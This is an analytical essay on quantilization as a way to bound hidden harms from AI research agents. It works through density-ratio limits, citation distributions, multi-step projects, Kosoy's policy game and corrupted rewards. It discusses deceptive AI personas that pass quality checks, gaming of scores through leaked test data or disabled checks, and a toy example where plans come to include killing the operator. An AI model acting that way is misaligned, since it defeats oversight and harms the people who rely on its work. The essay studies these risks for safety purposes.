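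Jermyn's first worry is that the model may write as someone who isn't good but sincerely believes they are. People who cut corners seldom describe themselves as careless in the writing the model learns from, so they fit a prompt for a careful researcher as well as careful people do. Reading samples may not reveal the problem, because their reports also look like good work. If these reports make up 1% of draws, a 0.01-quantilizer may return one every time.

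With no selection, the output is about as safe and as useful as the work of a random good person. Jermyn notes that such a person is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. Asking for someone who is both good and extremely capable makes the work better but the possible accidents larger. For example, the model might write as a brilliant biologist whose beneficial invention happens to make engineered pandemics easier. Jermyn points out that giving anyone more ability carries this danger, whether or not AI is involved.

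Prompting is itself a form of selection. If a fraction *s* of researchers fits the description in the prompt, conditioning on that description can make an output up to 1/*s* times as likely as it was among researchers in general. Applying a *q*-quantilizer to the prompted model raises the limit to 1/(*s* × *q*). With a prompt that fits one researcher in 100 and *q* = 0.1, the density ratio may reach 1,000, so a flaw that occurs in one report in 1,000 across the whole profession could appear in every report. In an extreme version of this argument, Carey's forum note *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) treats a prompted model as a quantilizer whose *q* is the likelihood that a human would write that exact prompt, and concludes that any guarantee is very weak.

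Taylor's theorem applies to any base, so the team can avoid Carey's tiny *q* by treating the prompted model as the base and measuring its cost directly. But then the team can no longer argue that the base is safe because human researchers are, and has to rely entirely on its own checks of the model's output.

There is a further danger when the quantilizer selects more strongly for good reports. The model can produce such reports by writing as a researcher more capable than anyone alive, as a real researcher having the best insight of her life, or as a deceptive AI pretending to be a capable and kindly biologist.

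The higher the team sets its standard, the more likely it is that a report that passes comes from a deceptive AI character. Suppose one draw in a million comes from such a character, which always meets the standard. If human characters meet it once in 100,000 draws, about 9% of passing reports come from the deceptive character. If they meet it only once in 10 million draws, about 91% do. Jermyn wrote in 2022, when AI authors of first-rate research existed mostly in fiction. A model trained on papers from 2026 would reasonably predict that an AI wrote part of an impressive report. Most AI-written research is not deceptive, but its presence in the training data makes a request for excellent research less likely to specify a human author.

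In the comments on the post, one reader considers the statistical trade-off between safety and selection fairly unimportant compared with the possibility that the training text was never safe. Another suggests asking only for the work of a pretty good biologist and repeatedly training the model on its own outputs, so that its standard for pretty good biology gradually rises. Jermyn thinks this is at least better than asking outright for a superhuman researcher, but he finds it plausible that a continuous path leads from an average human to a very dangerous model. After the first round, the training data is also no longer entirely human, because the model is learning partly from its own outputs.

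## How much usefulness the bound gives up

Even a team with a trusted base has to choose *q*, and a cautious choice makes the system less useful. MIRI acknowledges that a system that rules out extraordinary strategies avoids some of the risks of advanced AI but also loses some of the benefits. The loss depends mainly on how much better the best outputs in the base are than the ordinary ones.

### What a smaller *q* buys

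If scores follow a normal distribution, the top 10% of outputs average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, the top 1% average 2.67, and the top 0.1% average 3.37. Moving from the top 10% to the top 1% multiplies the limit on expected hidden cost by ten but raises the average score by only 0.9 standard deviations. Moving to the top 0.1% multiplies the limit by ten again and adds only 0.7.

Selection improves the average score much more if a few outputs score many times the mean. Under a Pareto law with exponent 2, doubling a threshold cuts the share of outputs above it to a quarter, so if 4% of reports score above 10, 1% score above 20. If the mean score is *m*, the top fraction *q* starts at a score of *m*/(2√*q*). The average score above any threshold is twice the threshold, so the top fraction *q* averages *m*/√*q*. For the top 1%, this is ten times the mean.

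In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the score follows a bell curve. This distribution also has a long upper tail, but a thinner one at the extreme. For a base cost of *k* = 0.05, the table gives the average score of the outputs a quantilizer keeps, with the guaranteed true value (average score minus *k*/*q*) in brackets. The normal column is in standard deviations from the mean. The other two columns use a mean score of 1, and the log-normal column assumes that the natural logarithm of the score has a standard deviation of 1.

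| *q* | Limit on hidden cost | Normal | Log-normal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.05 | 0 (−0.05) | 1 (0.95) | 1 (0.95) |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.75 (1.25) | 3.89 (3.39) | 3.16 (2.66) |
| 0.01 | 5 | 2.67 (−2.33) | 9.24 (4.24) | 10 (5) |
| 0.001 | 50 | 3.37 (−46.6) | 18.3 (−31.7) | 31.6 (−18.4) |

Long tails also increase the usefulness lost to the bound. The top millionth of a normal distribution averages about 4.95 standard deviations, and a team that stops at *q* = 0.1 gets roughly a third of that. The top millionth of the Pareto distribution averages 1,000 times the mean, and a team that stops at *q* = 0.01 gets 1% of that.

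### The best *q*

The guarantee is highest at the *q* where the threshold score equals the guaranteed value. The worst case already puts all the hidden cost on the outputs that the quantilizer keeps, so admitting one more output adds its score without adding any cost. This raises the guarantee if the output scores above the current guarantee and lowers it if the output scores below. In the example of 1,000 reports with evenly spread scores, the threshold score and the guaranteed value are both 86 at the best *q*.

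The same reasoning gives an exact version of Carey's fourth condition, that scores must rise steeply enough. Selection improves on imitation only if the lowest-scoring outputs score less than the mean minus *k*.

With *k* = 0.05 and normal scores, the best *q* is about 0.1 and guarantees 1.26 standard deviations above the mean. In the Pareto case there is a formula:

best *q* = 4*k*²/*m*², with a guarantee of *m*²/(4*k*).

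For *m* = 1, this gives *q* = 0.01 and a guarantee of 5, compared with 0.95 for imitation. The log-normal case is similar, with a best *q* of about 0.02 and a guarantee of 4.8.

A team with long-tailed scores has a strong reason to clean up its base. Halving *k* from 0.05 to 0.025 doubles the guarantee for Pareto scores from 5 to 10, but raises it only from 1.26 to 1.57 for normal scores. A long tail helps little when the base is bad. In the earlier case where half of all reports scored 40 points too high, *k* was 0.4 of the mean score. With Pareto scores, the best *q* would then be 0.64, giving a guarantee of 0.625, compared with 0.6 for imitation.

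### How research quality is distributed

Nobody has measured the quality of research directly on a large scale, so most of the evidence comes from citations. Redner's *How Popular is Your Paper?* examined 783,339 papers published in 1981. Among the most cited, the number of papers with *x* citations fell roughly as 1/*x*³, so the number with at least *x* citations fell roughly as 1/*x*², which is the Pareto law with exponent 2. Golosovsky and Solomon (2012), in *Runaway Events Dominate the Heavy Tail of Citation Distributions*, found nearly the same exponent in 418,438 physics papers from the 1980s. Papers with more than 1,000 to 1,500 citations had even more citations than the law predicts.

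Physics may be unusual. *Power laws in citation distributions* (Brzezinski, 2014) tested 2.2 million papers in 27 fields and rejected the power law in 13 of them, including mathematics and computer science. In the other 14, the tail corresponded to Pareto exponents between 2.2 and 3.7. If all scores in a field followed such a law, with *m* = 1 and *k* = 0.05, the best *q* would range from 0.02 to 0.1 and the guarantee from 3.2 down to 1.4. But the power law usually described less than 1% of a field's papers, so it is weak evidence about most of the outputs that a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would return.

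A log-normal distribution may suit the rest better. Yun, Ahn and Lee (2018), in *On the Heterogeneous Distributions in Paper Citations*, analysed 42 million papers and found that the citations a paper gains in a year tend to be log-normally distributed in every discipline, except in the year of publication. *Probability and expected frequency of breakthroughs* (2018) shows that a log-normal tail follows a power law closely over a long stretch and departs from it clearly only among the most cited papers, so the two are hard to tell apart in practice. The table has the same pattern, with log-normal and Pareto averages that are similar at *q* = 0.01 but differ by a factor of 1.7 at *q* = 0.001.

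Measured by citations, research is much closer to the Pareto case than to the normal one at any *q* a cautious team would consider. Quality is probably less unequal than citations are. Yun and colleagues conclude that a journal's reputation has a substantial long-term effect on citations, and papers that already have many citations may attract more because they are easier to find. *Heavy-tailed probability distributions in social sciences* (2023) presents a model in which all authors have the same ability and citations still have a heavy tail. It concludes that citation counts seem meaningless as an indicator of scientific value. That goes too far, because the model assumes equal ability without testing it, but the model does show that a few papers can collect most of the citations without being better than the rest.

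The gain from selection also depends on the type of work. If competent researchers all measure whether a known training method reduces false statements, their reports probably differ only modestly in usefulness, as in the normal case. Exploratory work is more likely to have a long tail, because an occasional project opens up a new field. Selection could therefore help most in exploratory work, which is also where we can least safely assume that a score never misses a large benefit.

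### Scoring errors in the upper tail

Even a score designed to measure quality can have a long tail because of scoring errors. In the Pareto example, the top 0.25% of outputs account for 5% of the total score. With *k* = 0.05, hidden costs also add up to 5% of the total score, so those outputs could all be worthless and the estimate of *k* could still be correct. The guarantee therefore falls to zero at *q* = 0.0025. An audit could easily miss the problem, since a random sample of 1,000 reports contains only about two or three from the top 0.25%.

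Kwa and colleagues found that when errors are heavy-tailed, very strong selection gains nothing over the base average. The *AISC team report* gives an example of the same effect, in which each error is normally distributed but its typical size varies at random from output to output. The most extreme scores come mainly from the noisiest measurements, so expected true value is highest at scores fairly close to the average.

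In principle, designers could avoid this loss without limiting selection. If they knew how errors were distributed, they could pick the output with the highest expected true value given its score. The AISC team considers this optimal when the beliefs about errors are right, but doubts that a real system could have such beliefs. The best outputs tend to lie where designers have little data on true value, so the system would depend on prior assumptions about errors. If those assumptions were wrong, the original problem would return.

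### Selection measured in bits

Picking one item out of 2ⁿ takes *n* bits of information. A *q*-quantilizer narrows the base distribution to a fraction *q*, which corresponds to log₂(1/*q*) bits, or about 6.6 bits at *q* = 0.01. One critic has argued that this makes the method useless. In the critic's view, a *q*-quantilizer performs about as well as an optimizer that pursues its goal freely but can specify only log₂(1/*q*) bits of its strategy, plus or minus a constant. AI safety researchers had already considered controlling a system by restricting its inputs and outputs and found the idea unsatisfactory, so the critic considers quantilizers a failure too.

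The argument must show that neither system can do much better than the other. Suppose a fixed computer program generates a numbered list of random draws from the base distribution. The optimizer can match the quantilizer by choosing an entry from this list. About one entry in 100 belongs to the top 1%, so the first such entry almost certainly appears within the first few hundred. The optimizer can specify that entry's number with 6.6 bits plus a few more.

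The quantilizer can match the optimizer only if short strategies are common in its base. If the base consists of random computer programs and each extra bit of length halves a program's probability, the best *n*-bit program makes up roughly 2⁻ⁿ of the base. A quantilizer with *q* at or below that fraction always returns something that scores at least as well as that program.

This second half doesn't carry over to a base of human research. An optimizer limited to a few bits might choose a short, drastic instruction, such as one that tampers with the scoring program. Such an instruction may be common among random programs but almost absent from the work of honest researchers, and then a quantilizer based on that work will rarely return it. Equal scores also don't imply equal risk, because an optimizer that always names the same entry on a fixed list has no useful limit on its density ratio.

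The first half applies to human research and limits how much selection can add. But the quantilizer adds its 6.6 bits to the information researchers have already put into their reports, and a report of several thousand words contains tens of thousands of bits. Choosing the most promising of 100 proposed experiments takes fewer than seven bits and could save months of work. In the Pareto example, 6.6 bits of selection multiply the average score by ten.

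Quantilization may be too weak for difficult discoveries. If a solution requires 20 independent insights, and a researcher has each one half the time, about one report in a million contains all 20. A 0.01-quantilizer can make any output at most 100 times as likely, so it returns a full solution at most about once in 10,000 attempts. Quantilization can make fairly uncommon successes routine, but it can't reliably produce something that human researchers almost never do. The bits argument therefore shows that the method is limited, which is a weaker conclusion than the argument's author draws.

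The forum post *soft optimization makes the value target bigger* suggests that if the base describes human actions, a 0.001-quantilizer is roughly as intelligent as one human in 1,000, though it warns against trusting this intuition too far. A field with 10,000 researchers already has ten people at that level. By this measure, the system would be a valuable colleague, especially if it worked quickly and cheaply, but it wouldn't surpass everyone in the field. The comparison also blurs the difference between a person and an output. One report in 1,000 may be an average researcher's luckiest work, and selecting it doesn't give the system the skill to repeat it.

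### Choosing *q* from measured errors

The calculations above treat *k* as known. The same post objects that designers usually know neither the cost function nor how much cost is too much. It proposes deriving the amount of selection from a measurement of how well the system predicts true value on ordinary outputs:

1. Train a model to give a probability distribution over the true value of each output, instead of a single score.
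2. Test it on ordinary outputs whose true values people have established. Its loss on each one is the negative logarithm of the probability density that it gave to the right answer. Calculate an upper bound *B* on the average loss over the base.
3. Add a constant *C* that makes every loss non-negative, and apply Taylor's inequality with this loss in place of hidden cost. After selection, the average loss plus *C* is at most (*B* + *C*)/*q*.
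4. Consider every possible assignment of true values that respects this limit, and choose the selection rule with the best expected true value in the worst case.

The resulting rule is often exactly a quantilizer. In some of the post's toy examples, it also drops the highest-ranked outputs because the model's estimates for them are too noisy. As the model's predictions improve, *B* falls and the rule allows stronger selection.

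The usefulness of this depends on how tight *B* is. Bounds from learning theory tend to be loose. For example, the post cites an upper bound of about 16% on the error rate of an image classifier whose actual error rate is about 1.8%. Overestimating *k* by the same factor in the Pareto example would raise the chosen *q* from 0.01 to 0.79. The true guarantee would drop from 5 to about 1.06, barely better than imitation.

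Measuring errors on fresh outputs usually gives a tighter bound. Suppose a team establishes the true values of 1,000 new reports from the running example, finds an average hidden cost of 1 unit, and knows that no report's hidden cost can exceed 100. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, then lets the team be 95% confident that *k* is at most 4.9. The best *q* is then 0.31, which guarantees 69 units, compared with 86 if the team knew *k* exactly. With only 100 new reports, the guarantee falls to 49.

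One commenter on the post points out that it will always be tempting to let the system optimize a little more. The Pareto example shows why, since halving *q* from 0.01 to 0.005 raises the visible average score from 10 to 14 but lowers the guaranteed true value, which nobody can see, from 5 to 4.1. The post's author accepts that the temptation remains, but hopes that people will be less inclined to change a calculated *q* than one picked by hand.

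### Comparison with current AI systems

Whether these gains are worth having depends on what a team could get without quantilization. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts on eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model or expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran every experiment on a single graphics processor. Each attempt was limited to 40 processor-hours.

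The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, typically needed less than half as much experimental compute as the best expert attempt on each task to reach the same score (2.3 times the efficiency, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its lead in the final score was much smaller. It improved on a deliberately weak starting solution 1.14 times as much as the best expert did.

The 24 experts were spread over eight tasks, so the best attempt on each task was the best of about three. Outperforming it is therefore weaker evidence than outperforming a selection from human work at *q* = 1/24. If attempts follow a normal distribution, the best of three averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, while a 1/24-quantilizer averages 2.14. In the Pareto case the figures are 1.6 and 4.9 times the mean. A 1/24-quantilizer over expert attempts might therefore match or beat Opus 5.5's final scores, particularly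 as Jaffe and Sherburn observed large differences between experts, but three attempts per task are too few to settle it. The results are still strong evidence against using pure imitation on tasks like these, since an ordinary expert attempt would usually do worse than the best of three.

Cost is a strong reason not to use human attempts as the base. An expert attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary, and an Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282. Collecting 24 expert attempts at one problem would cost about $219,000, enough for more than 770 attempts by the model.

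A fixed human base will also fall further behind the models. Since 2023, models' final scores relative to the experts have doubled roughly every 15 months. If that continues, a quantilizer with Pareto-distributed scores would have to divide *q* by four to keep up with each doubling, which would quadruple its limit on hidden cost. With normal scores, even reducing *q* from 0.1 to 0.001 doesn't quite double the lead over an average attempt.

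So far, however, the models have won by doing things that people also do. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions by originality, and none contained a component new to the literature. Neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. The human submissions were no more inventive: 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned a known recipe, and 8% modified an existing component. Much of the models' work may therefore lie within the range of a human base. TasteVal can't show how much a quantilizer would lose on problems that require a new idea, because nobody solved its problems with one.

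The bound also has little to protect against in TasteVal. Its designers chose tasks that are easy to verify and kept the final test data hidden, so a high score usually meant a good result. An auditing model checked for cheating, and none of the final submissions from Opus 5.5 broke the rules. When a score is this reliable, as with a proof checker, a team has little reason to give up usefulness to limit hidden cost.

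### Research that is hard to score

For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn created versions that didn't tell the model how its work would be scored. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the expert level to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scores visible, so they might also have done worse without them. The models usually responded by building their own tests. Opus 4.5 built its tests mostly from its own training data, and these tests often predicted the real score poorly.

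Even in the ordinary versions, the models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. The best experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. TasteVal's hidden test data can expose a false improvement, but a reviewer who only reads the report may miss it. A human base distribution has an advantage here because careful researchers check for noise even when nobody rewards them for it.

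For experimental research, the base distribution would have to contain plans, and selecting from them requires scoring work that nobody has done yet. Running 100 plans at 40 processor-hours each would take 4,000 processor-hours to answer one question. The alternative is to predict the results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier results from the same run. The models closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows.

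Experts also have trouble ranking plans. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimates that human researchers agree with its labels 77% of the time. Anthropic looked for pairs that people agree on, so agreement on ordinary pairs would probably be lower.

If scores and true values both follow a bell curve, these percentages give an estimate of how much selection improves true value. A score that puts 77% of pairs in the right order has a correlation of about 0.75 with true value. The top 10% by score are then 1.3 standard deviations better than average in true value, compared with 1.75 for a perfect score. If the score orders only 60% of pairs correctly, the correlation is about 0.31 and the gain is 0.54. At that accuracy, reducing *q* from 0.1 to 0.01 would add another 0.28 standard deviations but raise the limit on hidden harm tenfold.

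## Whether the bound holds over a long project

A research project is a series of choices, such as which question to ask, which experiment to run next and when to stop. An AI system could quantilize each choice separately, which would keep each choice's density ratio at or below 1/*q*. Whether that protects the whole project depends on how harm builds up from one choice to the next.

### When costs add up

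Suppose each step has its own hidden cost and the project's cost is the sum. If an ordinary human choice costs at most *k* on average at every step, the one-step bound limits each quantilized step to *k*/*q*, and *n* steps cost at most

*n* × *k*/*q*.

The expected cost of imitation across *n* tasks is at most *n* × *k*, and quantilization still multiplies the expected cost by no more than 1/*q*, however long the project is. For twenty unrelated reports with *k* = 1, the expected cost is at most 20 units under imitation and 200 under a 0.1-quantilizer.

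The average of *k* has to hold in every situation the system gets into, including those that human researchers would rarely reach. A team can estimate *k* for the tenth step of an ordinary project by auditing ordinary projects. But after nine quantilized steps, a project may no longer resemble the audited ones, and the audit then provides little evidence about *k* for its tenth step.

### When harm depends on the whole sequence

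Some harms come from a combination of steps. The probability of a whole project is the product of the probabilities of its choices and of the experimental results that follow them. The results have the same probabilities whoever makes the choices, so they cancel when we compare the system with human researchers:

density ratio of the project = product of the density ratios of its choices ≤ (1/*q*)ⁿ.

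With *q* = 0.1 and 20 steps, the limit is 10²⁰, and a system could reach it. Suppose that at each step one researcher in ten would check a change against the final test questions. A single check is harmless, but 20 in a row make the reported result worthless. If researchers decide independently each time, they make all 20 checks in one project in 10²⁰. If checking also earns the highest score each time, the quantilizer makes all 20 in every project.

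Real researchers' habits are more consistent than that, so bad sequences are usually more common in human work, which limits how many times more frequent they can become. But in the running example, where 1% of reports have the hidden flaw, two steps at *q* = 0.1 already allow a hundredfold increase, enough to put the flaw in every report. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

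A team can keep the ratio for the whole project at 10 by selecting more gently at each step. Over 20 steps, *q* must be 10^(−1/20), or about 0.89, so the system discards only the worst 11% of options each time. If the steps' scores are independent, follow the same normal distribution and add up to the project's score, the last column below gives the resulting improvement in that score, in standard deviations of ordinary projects' scores.

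| Steps | *q* at each step | Options discarded at each step | Improvement in project score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (whole project) | 0.1 | 90% | 1.75 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 37% | 1.34 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 11% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.977 | 2.3% | 0.55 |

The limit on harm is the same in every row, but the benefit shrinks as the number of steps grows. A team doesn't have to divide its allowance evenly among the steps. If a project's usefulness depends mostly on the choice of question, the system could use *q* = 0.1 for that choice and imitate researchers for the remaining steps.

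Keeping *q* = 0.1 at all 20 steps would raise the average project score by about 7.8 standard deviations. Ordinary researchers would do that well less than once in 100 trillion projects, so their record is almost no evidence of what such a project would be like. Someone answering Alex Altair's 2023 forum question, *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, similarly pointed out that a chain of 100 actions, each at the 99th percentile of human actions, is not a 99th-percentile policy and loses the usual guarantee. The respondent didn't think this ruled the approach out, because a system meant to cure cancer has to leave the normal human range somehow, and moderation at each step might bring some other benefit that nobody understands yet.

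### Selecting among whole projects

If the system treats a complete project as one output, the ratio stays at 1/*q* however many steps the project has. The bound then also covers harms that depend on the sequence of steps, because *k* is the average hidden cost of a whole human project.

Sampling complete projects instead of individual steps requires many more experiments. A team that samples ten proposals at each of 20 steps runs only the 20 experiments it selects, while a team that samples ten complete projects runs 200. A close approximation to a 0.1-quantilizer takes about 100 projects, or 2,000 experiments. Sampling complete projects does let the team score finished work instead of predicting how each experiment will turn out.

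Running the candidates can also do harm that selecting among them afterward can't undo. Suppose part of the hidden harm comes from the work itself, such as overloading other people's websites to collect data. If that part averages 1 unit per project, running 100 candidates does 100 units of harm, even though the bound for the one project returned is 10. Selecting among written plans avoids this, but each plan has to specify in advance what to do after every possible result.

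Long projects create another difficulty if very few ordinary attempts succeed. *The murderous shortcut* (Kwa, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which an AI system builds a Lego tower beside a human operator. At each step, the system lays a normal brick with probability 1/4, a wobbly brick with probability 1/4, or does nothing with probability almost 1/2. With probability 10⁻²⁰, it presses a button that kills the operator and also lays a normal brick. The task is to lay a brick at each of *N* steps, and the system picks at random from the plans that succeed.

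If wobbly bricks are acceptable, killing the operator brings no lasting advantage, and doing so remains unlikely until the tower needs around 10²⁰ bricks. In the other version, the operator is clumsy and knocks the tower over if it contains a wobbly brick. Once he is dead, wobbly bricks work as well as normal ones, so twice as many choices succeed at every later step. The odds that a successful plan includes the killing roughly double with each extra brick. At 65 bricks, such a plan is more likely than not to include it, and at 75 the probability exceeds 99%.

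This is consistent with Taylor's theorem. Only about one plan in 10⁴² completes a 75-brick tower, so picking from the successful plans means setting *q* at about 10⁻⁴², which makes the bound useless. At *q* = 0.1, the chance of a killing would stay below one in 10¹⁷, but the quantilizer would almost never complete the tower.

Kwa expects the same pattern when a system takes real actions that increase its power, such as copying itself onto 1,000 servers. In research, switching off an automatic check early in the project could have this effect, because careless work would then pass at every later stage. The game leaves out human oversight, and a person might notice the change before later steps made use of it.

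### Kosoy's game against an adversary

A middle option between selecting single steps and selecting whole projects is to limit how often the system gets into each kind of situation. In *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy (2018) works this out for a finite Markov decision process, which is a model with a list of states, a list of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

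Kosoy sets the problem up as a game:

1. A reference policy, such as the way human researchers work, visits each state *s* with some frequency *Z*human(*s*). Later steps count for less.
2. The system chooses its own policy, which visits the states with frequencies *Z*system(*s*).
3. An adversary gives every state a penalty of zero or more. Averaged over the reference policy's visits, the penalty can't exceed 1.
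4. The system receives its average reward minus *η* times its average penalty. The number *η* sets the size of the hidden cost, so it does the work of *k*.

The adversary does best by putting the whole penalty on the state whose frequency has risen most, as in Taylor's proof of optimality. The system should therefore choose the policy that maximizes

average reward − *η* × (largest value of *Z*system(*s*)/*Z*human(*s*)).

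With *η* = 1 and rewards from 0 to 100, a policy that averages 95 but visits some state 1,000 times as often as people do has a guarantee of 95 − 1,000 = −905. A policy that averages 80 and visits each state at most 10 times as often as they do has a guarantee of 70. Imitating people, with an average of 50 and a ratio of 1, has a guarantee of 49. If the system could choose any visit frequencies, the best policy would be an ordinary quantilizer over states. Usually it can't, because it has to pass through some states to get to others.

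Kosoy proves that a best policy exists. If the weight on later steps shrinks by a constant factor at each step, this policy can be stationary, meaning that it depends only on the current state. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose between actions at random, since always taking the same one could make some state occur too often.

A computer can also find the policy in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Kosoy's exact method is a linear program, which maximizes a quantity subject to linear constraints. Its unknowns are the guaranteed value and how often the system takes each action in each state. The constraints keep these frequencies consistent with how actions lead to states, rule out states the reference policy never visits, and require the guarantee to hold against a penalty concentrated on any single state. Dividing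 an action's frequency in a state by the total for that state gives the probability of taking the action there.

### Which research costs fit

All this assumes that the hidden cost is a sum of penalties for the states visited, and that each penalty depends only on the state, not on how the agent reached it. Some harms from research fit this assumption. For example, each hour that an agent spends overloading a website does about the same further damage. If a team limits the agent to being in that state at most ten times as often as human researchers are, the expected damage is at most ten times theirs.

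Tuning a method on the test questions is different, because the harm from each test run depends on the earlier runs. The team can include the number of earlier runs in the description of the state, but only if it has already thought of the flaw. Taylor's original bound doesn't require the team to have done so.

To cover flaws that nobody has thought of, the state would have to include the project's entire history. Limiting state frequencies would then limit the ratio for whole projects, and the computational advantage would disappear. With ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ complete histories, even before counting different experimental results. A linear program that is polynomial in the number of states would be too large to solve. The team would also need the human frequency of every history, and in an archive of 1,000 projects nearly every history would have a frequency of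 zero and so be forbidden.

The model also requires knowing the probabilities of what follows each action, and people run experiments largely because they don't know these. Kosoy's result therefore suits exploratory research much less well than routine work with a few well-understood states, such as scheduling standard tests on a computing cluster.

### One random choice for a whole run

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* avoids the multiplication by having the agent make a single random choice and stick to it. In the simple version, the agent wanders until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those whose reward is above its threshold and stays there.

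The paper measures performance by regret, the true reward per step that an agent loses compared with one that knows the true rewards. If at most a fraction *f* of states is corrupt, the long-run regret of the quantilizing agent is at most

1 − (1 − √*f*)².

For *f* = 0.1%, this is about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the result relies on the generous assumptions that high rewards are plentiful and that the agent can stay wherever it likes and never gets trapped. An agent that has to visit every state before choosing would also have to try every dangerous experiment once. Some limit on corruption has to be assumed, since Everitt and colleagues prove that without one, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

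Most tasks don't let an agent collect reward by standing still, so it has to choose among policies. Picking at random from the high-scoring policies may not help, because many of them can be different routes to the same corrupt state. For example, 100 candidate research projects may all score highly because of the same leaked test questions. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* compares a related worry to parenting. The commenter's children earn points for trying new foods and argue over which trivial changes make an old food count as new.

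The paper's remedy is to choose randomly among policies that draw their rewards from separate sets of states, with each policy's probability proportional to the size of its set. If the sets contain *M* states in total, at most *j* of them corrupt, and *δ* is the reward level they support, the average true reward is at least *δ*(1 − *j*/*M*). With *δ* = 0.8, *M* = 100 and *j* = 1, this is 0.79. But *δ* may be near zero for an agent that spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states, which makes the guarantee very weak. A research team can use the idea by preferring projects that earn their scores from many separate tests, because one faulty test can then do less damage.

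The table shows the average true reward in the paper's grid experiment, over 100 runs of a million steps each. The last column is the reward from choosing with equal probability among the good tiles (0.9 each) and the corrupt tile (0).

| Good tiles | Q-learning (standard agent) | Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
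| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

With two or four good tiles, the quantilizer did about as well as an even choice. With one good tile, it did much worse at the higher thresholds, including 0.8, the theoretically recommended value for a grid of 25 tiles with one corrupt. Empty tiles display a reward of only 0.1, so all three thresholds admit the same tiles, and the agent in the theorem would have done equally well with each. The shortfall therefore probably comes from the practical agent used in the experiment. The regret bound doesn't apply to this grid, where high rewards are scarce.

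Rewards varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.45 when there were two or four good tiles, because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays on it. Choosing again at each stage would even out the rewards but make at least one bad choice more likely. If every draw has a 10% chance of being flawed, 20 independent draws include at least one flawed draw 88% of the time. Separate draws are still better for reports that people use separately, because the reports are unlikely to all fail together. But for a safety argument that fails if any of its 20 parts is wrong, drawing the whole argument once is much safer, provided that the 10% figure applies to complete arguments.

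## Whether the bound survives a learned base distribution

All these limits assume that the system draws from the human base distribution itself. A team that needs hundreds of candidate reports on a new question will probably train a language model on human research and draw from the model instead. The model's distribution resembles the human one but doesn't match it exactly, and selection can magnify the differences.

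### The model's own cost and the human cost

Let *L*(*x*) be the probability that the learned base gives to an output *x*, and let *k*′ be the expected hidden cost of one random draw from it. Taylor's theorem applies to any base, so a quantilizer that selects from the model still satisfies

expected hidden cost ≤ *k*′/*q*.

This holds however poorly the model imitates people. But the team has to measure *k*′, and the result applies only to the exact system it tested. As Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, differences in batching, low-level code and numerical precision can make two servers running "the same model" produce meaningfully different outputs.

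For the bound to hold, the system also has to select among finished draws from the base. Carey instead trained new networks to copy the top-ranked demonstrations, and such a network can make an output more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base.

Supporters of quantilization usually want a stronger guarantee, that the expected cost stays within a known multiple of the human base cost *k*. For that, the model must nowhere give an output much more probability than people do. If *L*(*x*) ≤ (1 + *δ*) × *γ*(*x*) for every output, then

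*Q*(*x*) ≤ *L*(*x*)/*q* ≤ (1 + *δ*) × *γ*(*x*)/*q*,

and the expected hidden cost is at most (1 + *δ*)*k*/*q*. With *δ* = 0.5, the limit for a 0.1-quantilizer in the example of 1,000 reports rises from 10 units to 15, which a team could probably live with.

The condition is much harder to meet than it looks, because *L*(*x*) must be zero for every output that people would never produce, since *γ*(*x*) is zero there. A standard language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. Developers often restrict sampling to the 20 or so most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words), but this removes unlikely texts in general, not specifically the ones that no researcher would write. Carey proves that if a rule gives any probability to an output that people would never produce, its expected loss has no limit, because the loss from that output doesn't count towards *k*.

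### A limit on total variation distance

Suppose the team knows only that the total variation distance between the model and human researchers is at most *ε*. This is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event, and "the report is flawed" is one such event. If a fraction *p* of human reports is flawed, at most *p* + *ε* of the model's reports are, so

probability that the selected output is flawed ≤ min(1, (*p* + *ε*)/*q*).

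With *p* = 0.001, *ε* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.01, the limit is (0.001 + 0.02)/0.01 = 2.1, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The table gives the limit for *p* = 0.001 and several sizes of error.

| Distance from human work (*ε*) | Imitation (*q* = 1) | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 2% | 20% |
| 0.02 | 2.1% | 21% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 100% | 100% |

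Selection multiplies the model's error by 1/*q*, just as it multiplies the human flaws. A team that accepts a 5% chance of a flawed report could set *q* at 0.02 with the human base. With a model at a distance of 0.02 from that base, *q* would have to be at least 0.42. Imitation also carries over the model's error but doesn't multiply it.

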